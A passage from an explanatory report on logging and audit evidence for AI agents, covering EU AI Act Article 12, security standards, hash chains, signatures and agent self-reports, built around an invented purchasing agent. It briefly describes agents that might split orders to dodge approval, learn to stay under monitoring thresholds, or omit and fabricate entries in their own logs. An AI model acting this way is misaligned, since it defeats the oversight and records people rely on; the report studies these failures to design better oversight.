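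The company could write its rule for adding up orders in the same form. The function would return 1 if the day's orders to one supplier, including the proposed one, reach $5,000 and nobody has approved them. Step 9 brings the total to $4,800 and scores 0, while step 10 brings it to $9,600 and scores 1. If the two orders came from different tasks or different agents, neither path would contain both, so Σ would have to include the total.

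When several rules apply to one action, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Three rules that each return 0.2 give a combined score of about 0.49. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of rules could therefore block an action that no single rule would block. The formula also assumes that the rules are independent, which is doubtful when several of them respond to the same sensitive file.

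To save computing time, the software would keep a short summary of the path, such as the highest sensitivity level so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path at every step. A summary is enough to make the decision but not to explain it afterwards. With a running total of $4,800, the software would stop step 10, but the finance department would need the record of step 9 to learn which order the total came from. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want the audit trail to store the path and the shared state along with each score.

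Their paper contains no experiments. All three work for Kyvvu, a company developing this kind of software, and they say its scores so far indicate how serious a concern is, not how likely a violation is. They also leave two problems open. Fixed rules may miss a gradual drift in which every step scores low, and an agent that could see its own scores might learn to stay below the threshold.

### The hindsight argument

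Every test of significance is limited because its rules, even those about sequences of actions, must be written before the actions happen. People often learn that an action was significant only after it has caused harm, when it is too late to record it. Any threshold set in advance will therefore miss some cases, which can make recording everything seem appealing to a company.

The case for keeping a record is strongest for actions that leave no trace outside the company. If the company loses its copy of an order or an email, the supplier or recipient still has one. Nobody outside the company has a copy of a catalogue search or a note in the agent's memory. A company that recorded only its agents' effects on outsiders would therefore lose the evidence it could not even partly recover from others. It should still keep its own copy of orders, since the supplier may be its opponent in the dispute.

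Even a record of every event can lack details that later prove important, because somebody must choose in advance which details to keep. For example, in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a case about structuring, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that defendants knew their splitting of transactions was unlawful. According to a US Justice Department manual, investigators had generally not obtained such evidence in cases they had already closed. Until Congress removed the requirement later that year, a complete list of deposits would not have helped prosecutors meet it.

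Kaptein and colleagues note that whoever builds an agent system decides what counts as a step. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the software may treat the run as one step. The log would then include every step but nothing about what the script did.

The hindsight argument supports keeping some record of every action, but not full evidence. This record could be a single line with the time, task, tool, other party, amount and sensitivity of the data, together with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. Anyone can use the fingerprint to check whether a later copy matches the original, but not to restore the contents.

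Whether a line like this is enough depends largely on whether someone can get the contents back from elsewhere. It would be enough for the contract in step 4 if the contract database keeps old versions. The catalogue in step 3 may show different prices tomorrow, so the company would have to save the search results, or at least the ones the agent used. The company needs to consider this separately from whether the action is significant.

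The four kinds of violation in LatentRiskBench give a rough idea of what a brief record would miss. A line naming the recipient would help reveal that a message went to the wrong person, and a line for each approval would show when one was missing. Harmless facts that become sensitive in combination would go unnoticed if each file were labeled "ordinary". Drift from the user's task would be hard to establish without the text of both the request and the change. This is an inference from the descriptions by Cong and colleagues, who did not test records of this kind.

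Keeping the contents of every step also creates a risk, because the log would hold a second copy of the confidential prices. Kaptein and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the audit trail in two. The company would always keep the descriptive data and make it widely available for audits, and it would keep the contents of each step under stricter controls for investigating incidents.

### Significant to whom

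None of the seven criteria specifies whose losses, rights or data count. Suppose the agent wrongly recorded in its step 5 note that a small supplier delivers late. The company buys elsewhere at about the same price and the employee gets what she asked for, so neither has reason to ask about the note. The supplier loses business for months and may not know that the agent exists.

Shi and DiFranzo give a similar example, in which a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. The company that runs the agent may have a complete technical record, while the passenger receives no notice, no identifier for the action and no way to have it corrected. They reviewed 63 public documents on agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of the documents, but a way for people to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. The sample is not representative,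 since Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail. Companies may also have procedures that they do not publish, though an unpublished complaints procedure is of little use to someone outside the company.

Serving outsiders does not necessarily require recording much more. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an auditor needs details such as the permissions and the version of the policy in force, whereas an affected person may need to know only which action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. They recommend separate views for different readers, all linked to the same record by one identifier.

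Under the safest test, an action is significant if it matters to the company, the user or an affected outsider, because any of them may start a dispute. But almost any action could matter to somebody, and a company cannot know every outsider's circumstances. An order for $4,800 that the company considers small may be a large part of a supplier's monthly income. The company can, however, foresee which groups its agent's work affects, such as job applicants, passengers or competing suppliers, and set lower thresholds for actions that concern them.

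When a company decides which agent actions to record, it is unlikely to give much weight to the interests of people who have no legal claim against it unless a law requires it to. It has little incentive to do so, because it would pay for the records and they would mainly be used to support complaints against it.

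## Which events laws and standards require to be recorded

Laws and standards can require a company to keep records that mainly help other people. Some state what the records are for and leave the company to work out which events are relevant, while others list the events. The European Union's AI Act mostly takes the first approach, and the payment card industry's security standard takes the second. Neither text mentions AI agents, so a company has to interpret both to apply them to agents.

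### Three purposes in place of a list

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Notes that an employee writes up afterwards would not satisfy this. The level of traceability has to suit what the system is for, and the logs have to capture events relevant to any of three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee;
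- helping the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it after release;
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

The article takes its meaning of "risk" from another part of the Act, where it covers only risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent that unfairly rejects job applicants presents such a risk, but one that overpays a supplier generally does not. The overpayment could still matter for the third purpose, because deployers monitor the system's operation in general, not only these risks.

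The Act sets minimum log contents for only one class of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database the system checked its input against, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the other classes in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, have no prescribed minimum, and that these include credit scoring. He also argues that the three purposes concern the system as a whole. A provider could therefore log enough to serve them and still be unable to tell which lookup, tool call or model step determined a contested loan decision.

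Mahale is clearly right about the minimum list, because the text limits it to a single entry in Annex III. His reading of the purposes is more debatable. If a credit agent misread the income of applicants who had lived abroad, the provider could hardly identify this as a risky situation without a record of what the agent's lookups returned. The first purpose may therefore sometimes require detail about individual steps.

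Some compliance checks cover more than Article 12 specifies. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), an AI tool for finding compliance gaps, marks logs as deficient if they lack any of its "mandatory fields", including an operator ID and risk flags, although the article does not require these of high-risk systems in general. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts commented on sample compliance files, and a language model summarised their comments. The main complaint under Article 12 was that systems often failed to log intermediate decision steps. The article does not mention such steps, but the experts evidently considered them relevant to its purposes.

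A company can also hold itself to a rule that may not apply to it. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed tracing software and judged it good enough for identifying risks and for monitoring after release. The only gap it found was that the software identified the customer organisation but not the person who verified a result. The requirement to identify that person comes from the biometric list, so the gap matters legally only if the company's product performs remote biometric identification.

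### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

Most agents fall outside Article 12, including the purchasing agent. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), or has a use listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that working in one of these fields does not by itself make a system high-risk. Article 6 exempts some systems that do not pose a significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. An agent that converts job applications into a common format might be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants would be covered.

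A new task can change an agent's risk classification even if its software stays the same. If the purchasing company let its agent assess the creditworthiness of self-employed suppliers, the agent might become high-risk, because Annex III covers credit assessments of individuals. The company would then have to reconsider its logging.

Agents fit the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy", but groups of agents fit it less well. Mahale searched the provisions on high-risk documentation and record-keeping and found none of the words "agent", "multi-agent" or "orchestration". Because the definition is in the singular, he treats a chain of models and tools as one system with one provider and one deployer. But an agent may hand work to another company's agent, as in step 6 of the purchasing case, which can leave neither company with the whole log. Articles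 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

Both articles require logs to be kept for at least six months, while providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system's design, for ten years. If a job applicant first learned after eight months that an agent had ranked her, the logs might already have been lawfully deleted. Other laws can require a company to keep its logs longer. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

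Article 12 does not yet apply. A July 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Legislators said they postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready.

Mahale observes that the postponement leaves a gap. Since 2 August 2026, people affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as a refused loan, have had the right to an explanation from the deployer, but for about sixteen months the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the logs that could support one. He concedes that the right covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not how the system produced its output. A deployer could give such an explanation without logs, but the person affected would have no good way to check whether it was true.

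### The draft standards

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The European Commission has requested a logging standard, but Mahale found that the request devotes two sentences to what a log must contain and refers the standards bodies back to the Act, telling them to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12".

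An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is in preparation, as is a European standard that builds on it, prEN 18229-1. National standards bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, when outsiders can comment. Mahale reported that the enquiry ended on 20 August, and in September found no harmonised standard for the Act in the Official Journal. Providers therefore appeared to have no logging standard that would give them the presumption of conformity.

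*EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises earlier versions of both drafts. Under ISO/IEC 24970, three situations trigger logging: routine operation, automated monitoring (such as a safety check), and human oversight (when a user or operator intervenes). The log should also describe errors and how the system handled them, including retries and escalation to a person.

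The draft's provision on retries would help explain the $9,600 bill in the purchasing case if the ordering software had re-sent the order by itself, because a log that followed the draft would mark the second order as a retry. If the agent had made a second call, that might not count as error handling, so the log might not mark it as a retry.

According to VDE, the European draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes in its users or environment. It also requires providers to identify the appropriate events to record through risk management. The choice of events, which the Act left to the standard, would then go back to the provider. This may be unavoidable in a standard that covers both medical scanners and hiring software, but two providers of similar hiring agents could follow it and keep quite different records. An authority could at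 least compare each provider's log with its risk assessment.

### Lists in security rules

Older security rules look more concrete, but of the three best-known American examples only one contains a fixed list. PCI DSS, the standard for businesses that handle card payments, sets out in its requirement 10 the events that a business has to log:

- access by individual users to cardholder data;
- actions by anyone with administrative access;
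- access to the logs themselves;
- invalid attempts to gain access;
- changes to login credentials;
- starting, stopping or pausing the logs;
- creating or deleting system-level objects.

Each entry must identify the user, the type of event, when it happened, whether it succeeded, where it came from and what it affected. Businesses must keep the logs for a year, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. The main advantage of a list is that an auditor can check the requirements one by one. A business also knows in advance what the auditor will look for.

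The security rule under HIPAA, the US law on health information, has a one-sentence audit-control standard that requires covered organisations to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information. The duty depends on the kind of data a system holds, so it covers an agent that reads patients' files but normally not one that orders office chairs. The standard doesn't state a purpose or list events, so the organisation has to decide which activity to record.

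Control AU-2 in NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, gives examples of events to record, such as failed logins and the use of administrative privileges, but does not prescribe them. Each organisation writes its own list, explains why the events on it are adequate for investigating incidents, and reviews it at intervals it sets. This combines the two approaches, because the organisation starts from a purpose and produces a list that an auditor can check. The same method would suit a company's capture policy, its written rule about which agent events to record and in what detail. The explanation would be especially useful for agents, because someone would have to justify leaving out events such as catalogue searches.

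These rules mostly assume that a person logs in and performs the action. If an employee looks up a customer's card details, the PCI DSS log should identify her. If she asks an agent to do it and the agent uses a shared application account, the log entry may be accurate but identify only the account, not her. The problem gets worse when several companies are involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes, in its discussion of European data-protection law, that such workflows have no shared mechanism for combining the evidence.

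OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has a voluntary AI Security Verification Standard. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites item 12.4.2 of the standard, which names "security-critical proactive actions". This phrase comes closer to describing what agents do than a list of logins does, since "proactive" suggests a step that the agent takes on its own initiative. But someone still has to decide which actions it covers. Changing a password without being told to would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether choosing a new supplier would, even though that choice may be more likely to end in a dispute.

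Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a more specific record for agents that write software. Every session must have an identifier, the name and version of the program that runs the agent, and at least one timestamped event. The record of the finished work must also name an accountable owner. Naming the reviewers is optional, as is identifying the parent session that started this one. A record could therefore meet the requirements without showing that one agent had handed the work to another. It makes sense not to require the parent field for every session, since many have no parent, but a company that wanted to trace delegation would have to require it whenever a parent exists.

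### Failures between people and AI

Even a complete log of an agent's tool calls can omit what the people around it did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures arise from breakdowns in delegation and oversight rather than isolated bad outputs. One of its examples is an invented hiring process. In the earlier ranking example, the manager read only ten of 200 applications. An ordinary log might contain the applications, the ranking and her final choice, but it would not show that she never opened the other 190, or whether she treated the ranking as a suggestion or a decision.

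The paper proposes a minimum record that includes each transfer of authority, the system's intended and actual roles, the points at which people exercised oversight, attempts to correct misunderstandings, and who owned the final decision. In the hiring case, these entries could show how much of the decision the manager had left to the agent.

The paper also claims that logs without such information are insufficient under Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI do together. The article's wording gives this some support. The first purpose it gives for logging refers to "situations" that may result in a risk, not only to outputs. A manager accepting rankings without reading the applications could well be such a situation, because it endangers the applicants' rights. The deployer's duty to monitor the system's operation also gives the claim some support.

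Other parts of the wording count against the claim. Article 12 requires traceability of the system's "functioning", which does not obviously include the conduct of the people who use it. The legislators expressly required logs to identify the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification. They would have had little reason to do so if the three purposes already required this of every high-risk system. That argument isn't conclusive, since the biometric list is only a minimum and a hiring system's log may still need similar details to serve the three purposes. The most plausible reading is that Article 12 can require a record of some human actions when they bear on a risk, but does not require the paper's whole set.

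Article 14, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, is a more natural basis for the argument. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) takes this view and holds that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to support oversight. Whether a lawful log can also prove a particular finding is a separate question. The draft ISO standard would help somewhat, because human intervention is one of the events that trigger recording. But the manager's failure to read 190 applications is not an intervention, so it would not trigger a record. To capture that failure, the software would have to record which applications she opened.

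The paper's other example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case about wrong information from the airline's chatbot. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own answer, and the tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had said. The case shows that companies can dispute an AI system's role. It is weaker evidence that a new kind of log is needed, because a copy of the conversation would establish what the chatbot said and the rest was a question of law. An ordinary customer-service chatbot is also probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 12 probably would not apply to it.

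### A US bill on liability

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 12 for AI systems in general. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after several incidents in which agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the main federal computer crime law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage through hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. Neither MeriTalk's account nor Dickinson Wright's mentions a duty to keep records.

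The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) discussed it as a proposal for the incoming Congress. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it. Crowell & Moring also describe the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to write standards for organisations' secure use of agents. Such standards would be more likely than a liability law to list the events to record.

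Liability can encourage companies to keep records even without a duty to do so. A developer accused of having no reasonable safeguards would want records showing that its gate refused dangerous requests. But records can also harm the company that keeps them. If an operator's log shows that the agent probed other companies' servers a week before the attack, the log may help prove that the operator knew what it was running. A company that expects its logs to be used against it may decide to keep fewer of them, so a liability law is not a reliable substitute for a duty to record.

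### Three steps under both kinds of rule

Article 12 does not cover the purchasing agent as described, and PCI DSS would cover it only if the agent handled card data or worked in systems connected to that data. Applying their tests to three of the agent's steps still shows how the two approaches differ.

| Step | By purpose: Article 12, if the agent were high-risk | By list: PCI DSS, if its systems were in scope |
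|---|---|---|
| 4. Reads the confidential contract | Probably, if the deployer needs it to monitor how the agent uses data | Only if the file contains cardholder data |
| 7. Tries an unapproved supplier's portal and is refused | Probably, as a sign that the agent is not working as intended | Yes, if the refusal counts as an invalid attempt to gain access |
| 9. Issues an order for $4,800 | Probably, for the deployer's monitoring | No, unless the order involves one of the listed events |

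The contract in step 4 is confidential, but it contains prices, not card numbers or health information. PCI DSS and HIPAA protect particular kinds of data, so they would not require the company to log the reading just because it considers the file sensitive. Under AU-2, the company could add access to supplier contracts to its own list of events to log, if it foresaw the need.

Security rules cover step 7 best, since failed attempts have long been a sign of an intruder. But if the portal rejects the agent's login, the failed attempt may appear only in the supplier's log. If the company's own gate stops the request before it leaves, the company has the record, but an auditor may not regard a breach of a purchasing rule as an attempt to gain access. The OWASP wording could cover the attempt if the agent itself chose the portal and the company treats unapproved suppliers as a security matter.

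Step 9 is the hardest to fit under the security lists, because the agent had permission to place the order and nothing failed. Bookkeeping rules usually require the company to keep the order and the invoice, but not a record of how the agent came to place the order. Dickinson Wright notes that under a uniform law in force in nearly every US state, a contract can be valid even if software made it and no person reviewed it. The company could therefore owe the $4,800 even if none of the security lists required it to record which employee's request led to the order, or whether the gate had compared the amount with the $5,000 limit.

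## What turns a log entry into evidence

A log entry is good evidence only if it contains enough detail to settle the question at issue and an outsider has reason to believe it. If the company logged only the time of step 9, the name of the ordering tool and the word "success", the entry would be true, but the finance department could not learn from it what the agent ordered, for how much, at whose request or under which rule. A longer entry might include all of this, but the supplier could still object that the company had weeks to edit it.

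### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues illustrate the problem of detail with an agent that calls a database. The log records the call but omits the query and the data that came back, so an auditor learns that the agent looked something up, but not what. Two measures separate this problem from that of missing entries. Coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Fidelity is the share of necessary details that survive, averaged over the actions that do appear:

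coverage = recorded actions ÷ all policy-relevant actions

fidelity = average over recorded actions of (necessary details in the record ÷ all necessary details)

The necessary details are the smallest set from which someone could reconstruct what the action did outside the agent. For a database call, these might be the caller, the time, the database, the query and the result. A log that records only the time and the database for every call would then have 100% coverage and 40% fidelity. A log that records all five details for half the calls would have 50% coverage and 100% fidelity. The log with missing calls is more likely to mislead, because every entry in it looks complete.

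A log can also have a high average fidelity and still lack an important detail. If an order has ten necessary details and the log omits only the approval, the log's fidelity is 90%, but nobody can use it to check a rule about approvals.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues state this last point as their Proposition 1. It concerns structural rules, meaning rules that a program could check, such as "this tool requires prior approval by the user". Let π be such a rule and F_π the set of fields needed to check it. S_π is the set of steps whose records could supply those fields, and it must contain at least one step. F̂(s; L) is the set of fields about step s that someone can recover from the record L. Then:

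if some field f in F_π is missing from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means that the rule is undecidable from the record. The proof is that deciding the rule requires the recovered fields, taken together, to include everything in F_π, and they do not include f. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but it means that omitting a single field from a log's design can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many entries the log has.

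To check the purchasing company's rule on orders of $5,000 or more, an auditor needs the amount and the approval. Suppose the company's log doesn't record approvals. The auditor can still tell that step 9 complied with the rule, because the log shows an amount of $4,800. Taken literally, however, the proposition makes step 9 undecidable. It therefore works only if F_π is the set of fields that the particular case requires, which for step 9 is the amount alone.

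The missing field matters when the finance department asks whether steps 9 and 10 were really one $9,600 purchase, which would have needed approval. A manager may have approved the whole amount and the agent sent it as two orders, or nobody may have approved anything. The log would be the same in both cases, even if it also contained every catalogue search the agent had ever made.

An approval field in the log makes it possible to check a rule requiring approval, but the recorded approval may be false. The proposition doesn't cover rules that call for judgement, such as "get a fair price".

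### Questions a bare log cannot answer

A court or regulator may ask questions that do not match any of the company's own rules. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* tests whether a bare log, which shows that an action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it, is enough to answer four such questions. The table summarises the results, with an example from the purchasing case for each question.

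| Question | What a bare log lacks | Smallest addition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Whether the content was protected and the channel led outside | Labels for the category of data and the type of channel | An email to a competing supplier contains a price from the contract in step 4 |
| Could a person have intervened? | Whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop the action | Who held that authority, and how long they had to use it | A buyer could have stopped step 9 in the ten minutes before the order went out |
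| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether something sent on one side came from a source on the other | A link from the source to the message, with a label for each side | The second agent, which should not see contract prices, receives one in step 6 |
| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | Whether someone had granted it for this action and not withdrawn it | The grant, its scope, its expiry and any withdrawal, tied to the time of use | The employee behind step 9 had changed jobs the day before |

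The additions are labels, which connect an event to a legal category such as personal data, and links, which connect events to one another or an action to the authority behind it. According to the paper, a record must contain both, explicitly or in an equivalent form, before anyone can use it to establish a finding of this type.

Links are probably the more urgent of the two. If the company keeps the text of an email, a lawyer can decide a month later whether it contained protected data. The lawyer would find it much harder to establish whether a price in the email came from the confidential contract or from a public catalogue, since both may have listed the same price.

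The argument is partly true by construction, because the paper defines a bare log as one without the labels and links. Real logs often contain some of them. The paper describes a planned experiment to find out how much this matters. One panel of experts would receive a bare log, another a log with links, and a third a log with links and labels. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be wrong or trivial for these questions. The paper reports no results yet.

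Labels and links alone are also not enough, since someone may have applied them wrongly or in bad faith. They miss information that moves by a route nobody monitors, as when an employee reads a price on one screen and types it into another. The criterion does not cover questions about patterns, such as whether the agent treats small suppliers fairly, because those depend on many decisions rather than one event.

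### A bundle for one order

Koch and Wellbrock turn the question of detail into a checklist. Their minimum action-evidence bundle, which they require only for actions that change something outside the agent, has seven elements. Filled in for step 9, with invented entries, it could look like this:

| Element | Entry for step 9 |
|---|---|
| Delegated identity and scope of authority | The purchasing agent's account, acting for the employee who made the request; may order office goods from approved suppliers |
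| Policy identifier and decision | Purchasing rules, version 3; supplier is on the list; $4,800 is below the $5,000 limit; verdict: allow |
| State before the action | The supplier list and the remaining budget as they stood at that moment; no earlier orders to this supplier today |
| Proposed action and its exact parameters | Issue an order; supplier, items, quantities, delivery address, total of $4,800 |
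| Outcome of the check and any exception | Allowed without changes; no approval needed; no exception used |
| Handle for the outside effect | Purchase-order number and the supplier's confirmation number |
| Link to the trace, with optional proof that the check ran | Identifier of the task that began with step 1; signed pointer to the gate's log |

With a similar bundle for step 10, the finance department could probably explain the $9,600. If two employees had needed the same goods, the bundles would name different people and lead to different requests. If the agent had repeated an order after a lost confirmation, both bundles would lead to one request, and the bundle for step 9 would have no confirmation number. If the agent had split a purchase, both bundles would lead to a request for $9,600 of goods.

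However, the bundle contains only a link to the request. Reading the request changes nothing outside the agent, so a company that kept only the minimum records might follow the link and find nothing. The same can happen with the state before the action. Koch and Wellbrock give a hash, or fingerprint, of the budget as one example of this element, but the hash is of little use if nobody saved a copy of the budget.

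The bundle also only partly covers the four questions from the previous table. It largely shows whether the agent's authority was valid, provided the company also records withdrawals of authority. It is weaker evidence of whether a person could have intervened, because an override number proves that someone did intervene, but its absence doesn't show that anyone could have. The bundle has no label for how sensitive the data was.

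*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* asks for more detail on authority. Its evidence record contains the complete delegation chain and the policy clauses that produced the decision. The architecture's rules are deterministic, so an auditor can check the decision by running them again. For step 9, the auditor would compare the $4,800 with the limit in version 3 of the rules, even if the company had since changed the limit.

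### Hash chains and signatures

Someone can still claim that a detailed record was changed. A company can make changes detectable with a hash chain, in which each entry also stores the hash of the entry before it. Suppose someone changes the amount in the entry for step 9 from $4,800 to $480. The hash of that entry changes too, and no longer matches the one stored with step 10. To hide the change, the person would have to rewrite the entry for step 10 and every entry after it.

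A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. It connects an entry, or a batch of entries, to whoever controls the secret key.

Nian and colleagues rank records by four levels of integrity:

- Level 0, none: someone can change entries without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no code ties them together.
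- Level 2, hash-chained: changing one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3, signed: an outsider can verify the entries without relying on the system that made them.

This ranking leaves out who holds the log and the key. A company that controls both can rewrite the entry for step 9, recompute every later hash and re-sign the log. The new log would pass every check unless someone outside the company had kept a copy of one of the replaced hashes.

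*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who or what could have altered it unnoticed. An agent's own account gets grade 0. A log that the provider keeps and the agent cannot edit gets grade 1. Grade 2 requires signed entries and an outside witness that holds hashes of the log. Grade 3 also requires the record to come from a protected computing environment that can prove which software was running, so that the provider cannot invent entries.

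A signed log that only the company holds would reach the top level in the ranking by Nian and colleagues, but no higher than grade 1 on the scale by Ghanem and Al-Bander. The second scale is more useful in a dispute with a supplier, because the supplier has reason to distrust the company.

### What the protections do not prove

Even the best-protected record supports only limited conclusions. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists what each mechanism supports, assumes and leaves open.

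A matching hash shows that the stored order is the same as the one that was hashed, but not that the order was correct. If the agent copied a wrong price from the catalogue into the order before it was hashed, the hash will still match.

A signature shows that the key's holder signed, if nobody stole the key, but not that the holder had the authority to act. The purchasing agent could validly sign an order to an unapproved supplier, and the signature would help prove the violation.

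An outside timestamp shows that a hash existed by a certain time, but the event itself may have happened well before that. A timestamp also doesn't show that the log is complete, since the company could have submitted the hash of step 9 and left out the refused attempt in step 7. Numbering the entries helps expose gaps if someone controls how the system assigns the numbers, but an action that never received a number leaves no gap.

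Brömme gives the example of a human analyst who approves an agent's action, with a signed record that names the analyst, the agent and the policy version. The record makes it hard for the analyst to deny the approval later, but it does not establish that the analyst was entitled to give it or understood the consequences.

An entry can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report on a verification company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the company's software returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the point at which it stopped reading. A hash of such a page is correct but covers only the part the software read. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record should show whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. For the catalogue search in step 3, the record might show that the agent received the first 50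 of 300 results. Without that detail, someone could take the record as proof that no cheaper product existed.

### Records that the agent writes itself

All of these protections apply only after an entry is written, so they depend on the entry being honest and competently written in the first place. When an agent keeps its own log, the main account of its actions comes from the system being investigated. Brömme considers such reports useful but insufficient.

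*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example. A firm's policy requires a person to use a separate authorization server to approve every outside email that has an attachment. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, under an employee's name. The mail gateway shows that the email went out, but the authorization server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. An auditor who had read only the agent's log might well have accepted the confirmation as the approval.

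Zhao and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *Auditable Agents*, prove a more general result. If the purchasing agent places an order without a required approval and does not log the order, its log is identical to that of an agent that never placed it. Any check that uses only this log must give the same result in both cases, so it cannot reliably establish that every order followed the rules. Signatures and hash chains do not change this, because they protect only the entries that were recorded.

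It is easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than that it always complied. A single order without its required approval proves a violation, if the record of approvals is complete. Proving full compliance also requires evidence that there were no unrecorded orders. Zhao and colleagues assume in their model that an agent may omit actions but never invents them. If an agent could also invent entries, its log would be even less reliable.

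Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is to be expected because a hash chain detects changes to entries, not false or missing ones.

The purchasing company should therefore have its policy gate or ordering system write the main record of step 9, and use the agent's own log to explain it. This makes the record independent of the agent but not of the company. If the supplier disputes the order, the supplier's own confirmation or a hash held by a third party will carry more weight than any record the company wrote alone. Shi and DiFranzo similarly think the word "verified" should never appear without the name of the verifier, the evidence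 used and how separate the verifier was from the agent.

### Uses outside the courtroom

Even a company that rarely goes to court may need evidence of this quality. Monitoring software can alert engineers to failures, but Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard with prompts and tool names may still lack approvals, data categories and the identity of the caller. They add that when a policy gate stops a forbidden action before it does harm, someone will want an explanation, and that an allowed action still needs a trace.

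The purchasing case supports them on the question of detail. The finance department asks about the $9,600 because it must decide whether to pay for both orders or send one back, not because it is preparing a lawsuit. To decide, it needs the original request and the supplier's confirmation. Other people in the company can use the same records. According to Shi and DiFranzo, users need to see the important steps and the current state of the task, while developers need the detailed run and its errors. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* mentions incident responders, who may have only some of the records and must work out the most that a compromised agent could have done.

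The objection is stronger against signatures and outside witnesses, because a developer looking for a fault seldom suspects a colleague of forging the log. These protections matter when whoever keeps a record has a motive to change it, but that can happen without a lawsuit. In one case that Ghanem and Al-Bander analyse, an agent checks invoices and its operator later rewrites the list of exceptions it found. An ordinary log under the operator's control would not reveal the change. At the purchasing company, the employee who told the agent to keep each order below $5,000 might also be able to alter the log.

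It is unknown whether better evidence pays for itself. Koch and Wellbrock predict that companies with complete bundles will settle disputes more cheaply than those that log only final outputs, but they leave this for others to test.

Nian and colleagues explain that a signature can reveal changes made to a log entry after signing, but not before. A company that tries to save money by protecting its log only once a dispute seems likely therefore can't use the signature to rule out earlier changes. If it signs the entry for step 9 after the supplier has complained, the supplier can still argue that someone edited the entry the day before signing.

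## The costs of recording everything

Signing and chaining every log entry as the agent works takes very little computing time. Recording everything becomes expensive later, when people have to search the log, make sure it complies with the law, and protect it from intruders. Researchers have measured fairly well how much logging slows the agent and how much storage it needs, but they have hardly measured the costs of reviewing the log, protecting privacy and keeping the log secure, which are probably larger for most companies.

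### Delay

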